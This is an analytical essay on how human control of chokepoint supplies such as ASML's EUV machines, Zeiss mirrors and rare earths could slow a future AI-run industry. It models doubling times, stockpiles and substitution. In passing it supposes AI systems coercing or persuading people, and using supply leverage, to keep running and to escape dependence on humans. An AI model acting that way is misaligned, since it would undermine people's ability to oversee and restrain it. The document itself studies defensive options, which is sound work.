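# Cutting an AI-run industry off from human-held supplies: chips, lithography machines, metals and power equipment

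## What an AI-run industry would still need from human suppliers

An AI-directed industrial base consists of mines, factories and power plants run by AI systems, with the physical labour done by robots or by people following the AI's instructions. None exists yet. Several researchers expect that once AI systems can do most of the mental work people do, such an industry could grow by building more of itself, with robots building factories that make more robots and machinery, so that each round starts from a larger base. In its early years, the industry would still buy some of what it uses from firms and states that people control, such as the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If such suppliers stopped selling, the industry would grow somewhat more slowly, which would give the rest of the world more time.

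Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how this growth might unfold, begins with AI systems directing human workers. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that the AI could watch them work and advise them in real time. Forethought estimates that this stage would raise physical output about tenfold, once: roughly 2x from bringing ordinary workers closer to the best, 3x from running firms better, and 2x from former office workers moving into manual jobs. After that, people cannot work much more efficiently, so further growth has to come from robots. Eventually robots and other machines do every task, including making more robots. The machines replicate collectively rather than individually, through many factories that each produce parts for machines that produce parts for other machines. Forethought adds a later stage of microscopic machines,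 by which point the industry would probably no longer need most of today's suppliers.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Binder holds that the automated sector would need neither human labour nor inputs from the rest of the economy. This is true by definition of the finished system, but it is much less clear for the years when people and machines are still building it. Binder himself notes that the factories and machines for automating production do not exist yet, that the machine tools for building more robots are scarce, and that investors would have to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. When commenters on his longer technical post, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), pressed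 him on chips, he doubted that they would hold growth back, because chipmaking accounts for a modest share of the physical capital such an economy needs. He allowed, though, that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector of his tables. His answer deals with cost, so it does not cover the case where nobody will sell the industry a lithography machine, however much it can pay.

### Terms

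*Doubling time* is how long an industry takes to double its output. Money in a savings account that pays 7% a year doubles in about ten years.

A *chokepoint input* is something needed for production that has few suppliers and no quick substitute, such as heating oil for a household on an island with one oil dealer.

*Denial* is the human suppliers' refusal to sell, service or ship an input. The dealer stops delivering.

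*Stock in hand* is the amount of the input the user holds when supply stops, measured in years of current use. A household with half a tank left might have two months' supply, or a sixth of a year.

*Replacement time* is how long the user needs to make the input, or a workable substitute, at scale. If the household needs four months to get and fit a wood stove, that is its replacement time, and it has no heat for the last two months.

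A *surge* is a rapid but limited rise in human production, as in wartime mobilization. A bakery surges when it runs its ovens all night in the week before Christmas, but it can't raise output this way any further once it is using every night.

Much of what follows depends on the gap between how long the stock in hand would last and how long it would take to replace the supply. Growth widens that gap. A stock equal to four years of current use lasts four years if consumption stays flat, but a little under two if consumption doubles every year.

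### Self-sufficient AI, and why dependence can outlast human superiority

In a January 2026 post, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed a milestone for complete independence from humans: a self-sufficient AI population. This population includes AI systems and the physical infrastructure behind them: the chips they run on, the industry that produces and powers those chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. It is self-sufficient if the AIs "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if every human dropped dead, which would mean they had no remaining need that only people could meet.

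Even to keep running, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace power lines, generators and buildings. For a while they could add copies of themselves without adding hardware, for instance by training smaller models to imitate larger ones. Cotra expects these efficiency gains to run out, after which growth would require mining high-purity quartz, making silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, and constructing more buildings and power stations.

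A system could be capable of all this and still depend on people if it had not yet been deployed to do the work. Cotra gives the example of a world in which AI could run power plants through robots, but people still build and maintain the plants. If the people vanished, the AIs might not manage to build and deploy robots before the grid failed. She argues that chip factories and AI companies have strong reasons to automate and face few regulations, so she doubts that adoption within the AI industry would lag behind capability by more than a couple of years. She also calls this an open research problem.

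Machines may take over physical work later than mental work, and Forethought gives several reasons to expect this. The tasks that matter most for AI research are less varied than physical ones, documents and recordings already show how people do them, and they happen entirely on computers. A company that has trained a powerful model can also run millions of copies at once, whereas building the first few million units of even a perfect humanoid robot would take years.

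The state of robotics in 2026 fits that ordering. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* (2026) found robots picking goods in real warehouses with over 99% reliability, while most work that involves assembling or manipulating objects remained in the laboratory. Nobody had yet got a robot to connect the cables inside a cramped PC case. The closest thing to assembling IKEA furniture was a Berkeley robot that held planks in place while a person screwed them together. Robots typically took three to ten times as long as people, which Epoch AI considers a lesser problem because a machine can work twenty hours a day. The main obstacle was that a robot trained on one lock or one shoe had rarely been shown to handle another. This is a problem for an industry that has to repair itself, because breakdowns are seldom identical. The problem may be easing. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch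 up* (2026) notes that in August the startup Generalist announced a model that could learn a new task from a single human demonstration.

### Cotra and Lee on how long it will take

Forecasts of how long AI will need people differ sharply. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

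Part of the disagreement is about robot hands. Lee points to the human hand's many touch sensors and fine control, and to robots' difficulty in picking things up without crushing them. Cotra suspects that today's humanoids have adequate bodies but poor brains. Most of the evidence supports her. When Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in October 2024, human operators were apparently controlling them remotely, which suggests that software, not hardware, kept the robots from tending bar on their own. Binder adds that remotely operated manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has no sense of touch. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* also attributes the rarity of general-purpose robots to a lack of physical intuition, not hardware. This evidence doesn't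 establish whether a robot could service the inside of a chipmaking tool, which is harder than pouring a drink. But Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with crude hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with, as he puts it, bigger knobs.

Repair is the stronger part of Lee's case. A human body can work for decades, and a humanoid whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying. Lee accepts that once a good robot is in mass production its cost should fall along a predictable curve, but he finds it hard to predict when robots will become durable enough for that to begin. Current machines support his concern about durability. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, works for five to fifteen minutes before it needs ten minutes to cool. Agility Robotics found that some of its robots fell over when they crouched, and traced the fault to a circuit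 board that flexed over thousands of steps until a cable came loose.

A robot that no business would buy might still be good enough for an AI-directed industry that puts independence above profit. Lee agrees that if a thousand robot bodies were enough, the AI could keep replacing them even if they broke down every week. But he thinks the number needed is far larger, and that the work is too scattered for a small crew to cover. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, someone has to be there to do the 1% of the job that the robots cannot.

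Lee's third argument is about tacit knowledge, know-how that nobody has written down and perhaps nobody can. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he says, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Studies of other fields also suggest that tacit knowledge is hard to replace. The sociologist Harry Collins found that nobody could get a certain kind of laser to work without having spent time in a laboratory that already had a working one, as DevelopSense's *Tacit Knowledge Transfer Makes the News* (2023) recounts. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argued that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, a later programme would be closer to reinventing the bomb than to copying it. *Reshoring Chipmaking Capacity Requires High-Skilled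 Foreign Talent*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, says that engineers at chipmakers like Taiwan's TSMC pass on what they know best through on-the-job training and mentorship.

Cotra has two replies. The first is that companies will have trained AI systems on this know-how before it matters, because automating the Taiwanese engineer's job is profitable. The second is that more capable systems may work it out themselves by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error. The second reply is hard to rule out, since someone built the first laser without visiting a laboratory that had one. Tacit knowledge therefore seems to delay replacement, possibly by a lot, rather than prevent it permanently. The first reply depends on access. An AI that has spent years inside a chip factory, watching and advising its engineers, would have much more of this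 know-how when the factory's owners cut it off than one that has only the manuals.

Whether companies will train AI on such work depends on how profitable it is, which Lee and Cotra also disagree about. Lee doubts that replacing a chip factory's staff would gain much beyond their wages, since he assumes that machines already do most of the routine work and people are there to handle faults. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more factories, because demand for AI chips already strains TSMC. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that the incentive is strong for chips but weaker for the many obscure components further up the chain, which may matter more for denial. Globaia's *AI Chain*, an online map of AI's physical supply chain, has 109 stages, and at 32 of them a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. Some of the 32 may have ready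 substitutes and so not fully qualify as chokepoint inputs. Cotra replies to Collier that general-purpose robots will take over the obscure tasks too. If they do not, human suppliers may keep their hold longest on inputs that few people have heard of.

### What denial has to achieve

An AI-run industry would not have to be self-sufficient, since it could go on employing people. Lee grants that an AI might run a whole society through workers wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, if the workers put up with it, but he thinks this would take tens of millions of people. Cotra guesses that today's AI population also depends on tens of millions. She wants someone to track that number as it falls, because once it reaches thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to keep the AIs running. Cutting off supplies concerns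 a different and much smaller group, the people who control chokepoint inputs.

The question is then whether the AI-directed industry would lose more doublings from being denied those inputs than human production would gain from a surge. If an industry doubles every year and denial stops its growth for three years, it loses three doublings and ends up an eighth of the size it would have been. If human producers triple their output in the meantime, they gain about 1.6 doublings, since two to the power of 1.6 is roughly three. These figures are illustrative. A missing input might slow growth without stopping it, and a surge can raise output only so far.

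This comparison assumes that humans still control the suppliers and are willing to refuse. The automation that Cotra expects would undermine the first assumption, since an equipment maker already run by AI systems is not a human supplier in any useful sense, whoever owns it. Persuasion or threats could also make people less willing to refuse. But AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that a few key players in different parts of the world control the steps of chipmaking, and that an AI would find it much harder to win over everyone it needed there than to win over a small group of its own choosing.

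Which inputs count as human-held also depends on where the AI-run industry is. One that grew up in China would start with most of the world's rare-earth refining but without ASML, while one in the United States or Europe would be in roughly the opposite position.

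## How fast an automated industry could double, and what a missing input does

How much growth an industry loses when its supplies are cut off depends on how fast it would otherwise have grown. A three-year halt prevents three doublings if output would have doubled every year, but only one if it would have doubled every three years. The most detailed estimate of that speed is Binder's, which is based on the US government's industry tables.

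### From industry tables to a growth rate

*The AI Industrial Explosion* splits the economy into 398 sectors. For each one, Binder takes three figures from the 2017 tables and related statistics, all per dollar of yearly output: the materials and services the sector uses up, the buildings and equipment it needs, and how much of that capital wears out each year. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value a year and buildings 2 to 4%. He also counts roads, water systems and public power utilities because private firms rely on them, which raises the capital in the model from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion.

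An economy with a single product shows how such figures yield a growth rate. Suppose factories make only machines. Each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents' worth of machines as material, wears out 5 cents' worth, and needs 75 cents' worth standing in the factory. Of every dollar, 45 cents is left over. If the owners put all of it into new factories, every 75 cents of capital gains 45 cents a year, so the economy grows at 60% a year. With *a* for materials, *d* for wear and *k* for capital, all per dollar of output, the growth rate is

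g = (1 − a − d) / k

The doubling time is ln 2 / g, or roughly 0.69 / g, which here comes to a little under 1.2 years. (Growth compounds continuously in all these formulas, as it does in Binder's.)

With many sectors, the leftover must also consist of the right goods. A surplus of shoes will not build a steelworks. Binder therefore writes the same balance for every sector at once:

(I − A − D) x = g K x

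Here *x* lists the output of each sector, and I is the identity matrix, which stands for the output itself. A, D and K are tables of the materials, replacements for worn capital, and capital that each sector needs from every other. The left side is what remains of each good after supplying materials and repairs. The right side is the new capital that all the sectors together need to grow at rate *g*. Solving the equation gives the maximum growth rate and the mix of sectors that can sustain it. Economists call this rate the Von Neumann growth rate.

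That mix is very different from today's economy. Construction rises from 4.7% of US output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robot-making accounts for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%.

Binder added these last two sectors to replace the workers. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and, working nearly around the clock, does the work of about four employees. A server with eight AI chips, together with its share of the data centre, costs about $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers. The 130-worker figure rests on Joe Carlsmith's estimate of how much computation it takes to match a human brain, and the plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of ten thousand.

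Input-output tables have a decent record of projecting material needs. In 1945 Wassily Leontief, who invented the method, used them to project US steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. But he was projecting an economy much like the one that produced his data, while Binder applies such tables to an economy in which machinery has sixteen times its present share.

### The doubling times

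Binder begins with free labour, then adds the costs and delays one by one. *Emergency running*, a category from the US Census Bureau's survey of factories, is the most a plant could produce if it dropped all limits on hours and shifts, as in wartime, but still stopped for maintenance. *Round-the-clock running* is a theoretical ceiling of 168 hours a week with no stops. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two.

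| Assumptions, added one at a time | Doubling time, emergency running | Doubling time, round-the-clock running |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.82 years | 0.50 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.88 years | 0.55 years |
| Mining and energy need twice the capital | 0.99 years | 0.58 years |
| Equipment takes 1 month and buildings 6 months to come into use | 1.2 years | 0.73 years (9 months) |
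| Households consume part of the output | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

Delays slow growth because the goods tied up in a half-built factory produce nothing while the rest of the economy grows. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, an economy grows almost fivefold during a two-year construction project. When Binder assumes a delay of six months for equipment and two years for buildings, the growth rate at emergency running falls from 0.79 to 0.46, a doubling time of 1.5 years. Suppliers who only delivered late would therefore slow such an industry's growth but not stop it.

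The estimated doubling time does not depend much on using American data. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser tables. He left out Ireland, because multinationals' profit-shifting inflates its measured output, and the United Kingdom, because its capital figures look faulty. The rest gave doubling times from 1.0 years in France and Finland to 1.8 years in Germany. He could not find reliable data for China, though he expects somewhat faster growth there.

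These estimates assume an economy already run entirely by machines, using the production methods of 2017. Better technology would speed up growth, and incomplete automation would slow it. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, remarked that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems fair, but the possible speed is the useful figure for denial because it determines how far a year's interruption could set the industry back.

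### The slower start

An economy cannot switch at once to the fastest-growing mix, because today it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. Binder modelled this transition separately, using a simplified set of 71 sectors. In the model, a planner chooses where to invest at each moment while households keep consuming what they do today. Machinery and metals, which start small, double within months. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the important sectors, because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Binder treats them as the best single measure of the economy's size.

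At emergency running, utilities double after 2.4 years, quadruple after 3.8, and reach eight times their starting size after 4.9. These figures assume that new capital starts work immediately. With a delay of half a year for buildings and about five weeks for equipment, the first doubling takes about four years. With a half-year delay on all new capital and saving limited to half of output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. The robot population passes 20 million around the fourth year.

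In a simpler version of the model, Binder imagines an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and also receives steady investment from the ordinary economy. Total output doubles in about five years if that investment is 13% of GDP, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, and in about twelve years if it is 0.1%. An embargo that cut the investment by more than 99% would therefore delay the doubling by only about seven years.

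This is discouraging for anyone hoping to hold back such an industry by general economic pressure, because compound growth makes up for a small start fairly quickly. But the result holds only if the remaining 0.1% still includes some of everything the automated sector cannot make. If it includes bulldozers and steel but no lithography machines, the sector has to make its own or do without them, and the formula no longer applies.

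### Forethought's estimates

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar speed with a rougher method in Forethought's note. Their first estimate starts from US manufacturing, which in 2022 added about $2.6 trillion of value using about $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints billions, evidently by mistake). At that rate, it would take about two years to add as much value as its capital was worth. Running factories around the clock, with AI managers making them two to four times as productive, might cut this to a year or less.

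Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the average productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a robot costing $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because the robots would need new factories, and building factories in weeks would be enormously expensive. They then shorten it to about a year because design and management would be cheaper. They put less weight on this method than on the factory comparison.

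The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it appears, because Forethought thanks Binder and a colleague for suggesting the factory comparison, and both calculations use capital figures from the same US agency. Forethought's estimate is also less certain than its note's headline suggests. The main text has robots doubling in about a year, but the appendix, after weighing real-world considerations, settles on a few years rather than months or decades. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years.

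The economist Robin Hanson expects much faster doubling. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he estimates that factories can double their capital in a few weeks to a few months, and argues that without the need for human workers the whole economy might double every month or so. This is hard to square with the two-year figure for American manufacturing. An economy also has to reproduce its buildings and power stations, and expanding power generation takes an especially large amount of capital.

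Davidson and Hadshar also expect the doubling time to shrink. Costs usually fall as an industry gains experience, and from the record of other industries they estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. By analogy with fruit flies and rats, they put the shortest eventual doubling time at days or weeks. An AI-run industry might therefore grow slowly at first and very fast later. If so, withholding supplies would be most useful in the early years.

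### Nobody in these models can refuse to sell

Binder's growth-rate model assumes a closed economy with no exports or foreign suppliers. The economy makes everything it needs. His transition model holds imports and exports at today's level, and all additional production comes from domestic factories. Neither model includes an outside supplier refusing to sell.

The transition model also assumes that domestic industry can make more of everything it now imports. The tables count a Dutch lithography machine as a dollar amount of machinery, and the model lets a machinery sector with enough capital produce more dollars' worth of machinery, whether or not anyone in it knows how to build lithography machines. This simplification is reasonable for Binder's question of whether capital, minerals or construction delays would prevent rapid growth, but estimating the effect of being denied imports requires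 other methods.

The tables help show which inputs would slow growth if they became expensive. Binder tested a twentyfold increase in the capital that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need for each tonne of metal. The growth rate at emergency running falls from 0.79 to 0.75, which lengthens the doubling time by about two weeks. Oil and gas extraction is a much bigger part of the economy, and the same increase there cuts the growth rate to 0.23, a doubling time of three years. If an input is a small part of the total and a replacement exists at some price, the industry pays that price and carries on. A supplier's refusal to sell does the most damage when no replacement exists at any price for some years.

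### Consumables, components and tools

What happens next depends on how production uses the missing input.

A *consumable* is something that production uses up, such as the electricity in an aluminium smelter or the fuel in a power station. When it runs out, existing machines that depend on it stop. This is the quickest and most severe effect of a missing input, but it also reverses quickly, since the idle machines can restart once supply returns.

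A *component* is something built into each product, such as the magnets in a motor or the chips in a robot. When the stock runs out, the industry can make no more of that product. The robots and motors it has already made keep working, so the industry stays the same size.

A *tool* is a machine that makes the product, such as a lathe, a press or a lithography machine. If nobody will sell the industry more tools, the ones it has keep running, and output stays at its old level until they wear out. The stock of products keeps rising by the same number each year instead of doubling.

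Suppose an AI-run industry has a million robots and has been doubling them every year, so that it is building about 690,000 a year when the supply of one input stops. If that input is a component, and none is in stock, production stops and the industry still has a million robots three years later. If it is a tool, the industry can keep building at the same rate but can't speed up, and it has about 3.1 million robots after three years. With no interruption, it would have had 8 million.

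A supplier further back along the supply chain might refuse to sell the machines that make the tools, such as those that polish the mirrors for lithography. The industry could then add the same number of tools each year, so its robot production would rise linearly, and after three years it would have 5.2 million robots. The number of robots follows the first terms of the series for exponential growth, 1 + gt + (gt)²/2 and so on, with one more term for each step back along the chain to the missing input.

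| What the supplier withholds | Effect once the stock is gone | Doublings lost after 3 years | Doublings lost after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumable | Existing machines stand idle | 3, and all output meanwhile | 5, and all output meanwhile |
| Component | No new products | 3 | 5 |
| Tool | Constant production | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Machine that makes the tool | Production rises in a straight line | 0.6 | 1.6 |

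These figures assume that growth would have continued at one doubling a year, that the whole industry depends on the input, that nothing wears out and that nobody finds a substitute. If the tools instead lose 15% of their capacity each year, the loss after five years rises from 2.8 doublings to 3.2. Depreciation statistics probably overstate the loss from wear, because they include machines that owners scrap when something better comes along, and an industry under embargo would keep those machines.

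Lithography machines are the most famous chokepoint, but withholding new ones takes years to have much effect, because they are tools and the industry can keep using those it has. Withholding magnets and chips for robots has an effect sooner, unless the industry has large stocks. A supplier of tools can act faster by no longer servicing the machines it has already sold. Spare parts and maintenance are consumables, and a machine that needs a new part every few months might last only a little longer than the spares.

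Many inputs belong in more than one row. A chip is a component when it goes into a robot, and part of a tool when it goes into the data centre that directs the robots. Binder's tables also group inputs differently. Table A includes both consumables and components as materials a sector uses up, while tools appear in the capital table, K, and the wear table, D.

### How long a stock lasts

Before any of this begins, the industry can use what it has. If use grows at rate *g*, a stock worth *s* years of current use lasts

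t = (1/g) ln(1 + g s)

years. The formula comes from adding up use over time. If the industry now uses one unit a year, after *t* years it will have used (e^(gt) − 1)/g units altogether. Setting this equal to *s* and solving for *t* gives the result.

For an industry that doubles every year, *g* is ln 2, or 0.693. Five years' stock then lasts ln(1 + 3.47) / 0.693, or about 2.2 years. One year's stock lasts nine months, ten years' stock lasts three years, and twenty years' stock lasts a little under four. Doubling the stockpile makes it last at most one doubling time longer. With Binder's growth rates after delays, the five-year stock lasts 2.3 years at emergency running and 1.8 at round-the-clock running.

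This helps the suppliers, because a fast-growing industry quickly uses up even an enormous reserve. The reserve is still valuable to the industry, which grows by a factor of 1 + gs before the reserve runs out. With five years' stock, the industry reaches about 4.5 times its size at the start of the embargo, or 2.2 doublings.

If the industry needs five years to make a missing component for itself, it grows for 2.2 years and then stands still for 2.8, losing 2.8 doublings. If it needs only two years, the embargo doesn't slow its growth, though finding a replacement still takes effort. The table above suggests that the loss over the same gap would be smaller for a tool, because the installed machines would still be working.

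A buyer who saw an embargo coming would also buy early. Doubling a five-year reserve to ten years would keep the industry running only about ten months longer, but that may be worth buying if the input is cheap. Magnets and powders are easier to hoard than machines that need regular servicing by the maker's engineers. A replacement also has to match the size the industry has reached by the time it arrives. A pilot plant that could have supplied the whole industry on the day of the embargo would meet less than a quarter of its needs once the industry had grown 4.5-fold.

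### What a surge in human production is worth

While the AI-run industry grows, people can also raise their own output. If they raise it by a factor of S and then hold it there, the AI-run industry takes

T log₂ S

years to grow by the same factor, where T is its doubling time. Then the ratio between the two is back where it started. A 16-fold surge is four doublings, so it is worth four years if T is one year. Sixteen is a round number for the sake of arithmetic, and whether human factories could manage it depends on the product.

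At Binder's nine-month doubling time, the industry would take just under three years to catch up with the same surge, and at a 1.2-year doubling time it would take nearly five. Catching up would take considerably longer during the slow start, when the first doubling might take four years. It would take less time if the industry speeds up as it gains experience. If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, near the middle of Davidson and Hadshar's range, catching up takes 3.5 years. If it halves after every doubling, the fast end of their range, catching up takes less than two.

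A slower surge gives people a smaller advantage before the AI-run industry catches up, but it doesn't change the date of catching up as long as they finish the surge before then. If the surge takes three and a half years to reach full output and the industry catches up after four, people have an advantage for only a few months.

Complete denial is easy to compare with this. If the industry stops growing for four years when it would have doubled every year, it loses four doublings, which equals the 16-fold surge. Most denial would be less complete. Suppose that losing an input forces the industry to use a slower process or a worse part, and this lengthens its doubling time from T to T′. It then loses (1/T − 1/T′) doublings each year, and its losses equal the surge after

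log₂ S / (1/T − 1/T′)

years. If the doubling time goes from one year to two, the industry loses half a doubling a year, and matching a 16-fold surge takes eight years. If it goes from one year only to 1.2, matching the surge takes 24 years. Partial denial works slowly, while a surge delivers its benefit early and then adds nothing more.

The eight-year figure is not very reliable because it assumes that both doubling times stay constant for eight years, during which the undisturbed industry would grow 256-fold. An industry that size would probably have found a way around the missing input long before then, or changed its technology so much that the comparison would be meaningless.

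People can combine denial with the surge. If denial lengthens the doubling time from one year to a year and a half, the 16-fold surge offsets the AI-run industry's growth for six years instead of four. Denial also frees supplies for the surge, since human factories can buy the machines that the AI-run industry cannot.

### Substitution

Binder's equation assumes that each dollar of output needs fixed amounts of every input, so extra steel can't make up for missing copper. Real producers change their mix of inputs, so the equation, taken literally, overstates the effect of denying one. It implies that if any one of the 398 sectors disappeared, every sector that bought from it would stop, and so would all their customers.

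Economists often describe this with a formula in which inputs can partly replace each other, called a *constant elasticity of substitution* function. For two inputs L and K with equal weight, output is

Y = (0.5 L^ρ + 0.5 K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies the formula to AI research, with L as the thinking that AI systems do and K as computing power, and illustrates it with ρ = −0.2. If K stays fixed, adding more L raises output only towards a ceiling, which with these values is 32 times the starting level. The scarce input eventually limits production, but at a much higher level than if the inputs had to be used in fixed proportions.

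The same formula shows what happens when an input shrinks. If K falls to a tenth while L stays the same, a fixed recipe cuts output to 10%. With ρ = −0.2, output falls to about 28%. With ρ = −2, where the two inputs replace each other less easily, it falls to 14%. Whenever ρ is negative, output falls to zero if K disappears. A partial shortage is therefore milder than a fixed recipe implies, but a complete absence is just as bad. Smuggling, recycling and a single defecting supplier matter because a small supply sustains more output than its size suggests.

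Binder lists several substitutes, though he has worsening ores in mind. Aluminium conducts 61% as well as copper, so an aluminium conductor needs about 1.6 times the cross-section, but it weighs half as much. Aluminium motors and transformers are about 1.3 times as large. Lithium batteries can do without cobalt, and many already do. Ferrite magnets can replace rare-earth ones but store roughly a tenth of the magnetic energy. Depending on the input, substitution can make a motor slightly bulkier or much worse, and some inputs have no known substitute.

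A poor substitute can slow the whole economy if everything depends on it. *The AI Industrial Explosion* later sets out the limit for energy. An economy that runs on solar panels cannot grow faster than the panels can produce the energy used to make them, even if everything else is free. If that takes two years, the growth rate would be capped at 0.5 a year, so the economy could double no faster than about every 1.4 years.

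Binder's cost tests give some idea of how much substitution might slow an AI-run industry. When he makes robot bodies ten times as expensive and assumes that replacing labour takes ten times as much computing, the doubling time at emergency running, before mining costs and delays, rises from 0.88 years to 1.5. If denial slowed the industry this much by forcing it to build robots and computers from much worse parts, its losses would, by the formula above, match a 16-fold surge after a little more than eight years. That is a slow effect for a severe embargo, and the estimate assumes that the industry is already producing the substitutes.

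In practice, the industry would have to develop substitutes before it could use them. A motor maker that switches from copper to aluminium has to redesign the motor, change the winding machines, and alter the equipment that holds the larger motor. AI engineers might do the design work in days, but they would still have to build the new machines, test them, and run them long enough to find out what breaks. Replacement time includes all of this, and until the substitute is ready, the industry depends on its stock of the missing input.

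## Lithography machines

A lithography machine prints circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer, the thin disc that a factory later cuts into chips. A modern chip has many patterned layers, and each needs at least one exposure, so a wafer passes through these machines dozens of times. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that print with it.

### How an EUV machine prints

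The finest pattern a machine can print depends mostly on the wavelength of its light:

R = k₁ λ / NA

Here R is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines, λ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. The previous generation of machines uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres in the best of them. *Immersion* versions keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35 and brings the minimum R down to about 36 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so the minimum R is about 10 nanometres even with a modest NA of 0.33.

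ASML's machines make EUV light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Each hit turns tin into plasma at about 200,000°C, which gives off EUV light. A curved mirror gathers the light and sends it on to further mirrors. The machine uses mirrors instead of lenses because glass absorbs EUV. Air absorbs it too, so the light's whole path is in a vacuum.

Each mirror also absorbs some of the EUV light and reflects about 70% at best, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections. The source therefore has to be very bright. Current commercial machines produce more than 600 watts of EUV light, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*, a syndicated summary of a Korea Herald report.

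The light bounces off the mask, a patterned mirror that carries the circuit at four times its final size, and the remaining mirrors shrink the image onto the wafer. The mask and the wafer ride on moving stages, and the machine prints the wafer one rectangle at a time. ASML's current standard model handles 230 wafers an hour, or one every 16 seconds. In that time the wafer stage must bring about a hundred rectangles under the light and align each with the layer beneath to within a nanometre or two.

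### Why each part has its own supplier

ASML assembles the machine from hundreds of thousands of parts supplied by more than 800 companies, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*. Most of these suppliers have competitors, but a few do not. The German firm Trumpf makes the lasers, and another German firm, Zeiss, makes the mirrors. The American firm Cymer developed the tin source with ASML, which bought Cymer in 2013.

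The mirrors are the clearest example of how one company becomes the only supplier of a part. Each takes months to make. Polished metal hardly reflects EUV light, so Zeiss coats each mirror with up to 100 very thin layers, alternating silicon and molybdenum. A single boundary between the two reflects very little, but if each pair of layers is about 7 nanometres thick, roughly half the wavelength, the weak reflections reinforce one another. If the thickness drifts, the mirror reflects the wrong wavelength, and bumps on the surface scatter the light and blur the pattern.

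Zeiss learned to do this over many years for a single customer. A second mirror maker would have to spend as long learning, only to compete for the same customer, which helps explain why nobody has tried. Ahn Jin-ho, who studies EUV at Hanyang University in Seoul, told the Korea Herald, "Even ASML could not build an EUV machine without Zeiss." Zeiss could therefore halt production of EUV machines by itself, and an industry cut off from them would have to replace Zeiss as well as ASML.

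Lithography suppliers can also depend on Chinese materials. In the personal newsletter *Chip Wars Update*, kdwalmsley says that China found a German company that used Chinese rare earths in coating materials for ASML and put it on an export-control list. An AI-directed industry that controlled Chinese refining might therefore be able to respond to a refusal to supply lithography machines by withholding rare earths.

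### ASML's output is growing more slowly than the modelled industry

ASML sold 17 standard EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026 for about $4.6 billion, or $270 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). It expects to make about 65 in the full year, up from 44 in 2025. It also makes a few *high-NA* EUV machines, which print finer lines and cost more. In its July results, ASML (2026) said that it would raise capacity for both EUV and immersion DUV machines by 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. For standard EUV machines, that would mean about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML can make about 130 immersion DUV machines a year.

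By October, ASML's managers had told investors that the output planned for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand and that they were studying a larger increase for 2028. Some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

At 30% annual growth, ASML's output would double about every 2.6 years. Binder's automated economy, once he allows for construction delays, doubles in 1.2 years at emergency running. Over five years, ASML's output would grow 3.7-fold and Binder's economy about 18-fold. An AI-run industry that needed its computing power to grow in step with everything else would therefore fall behind for lack of lithography machines, even if it bought every one ASML made.

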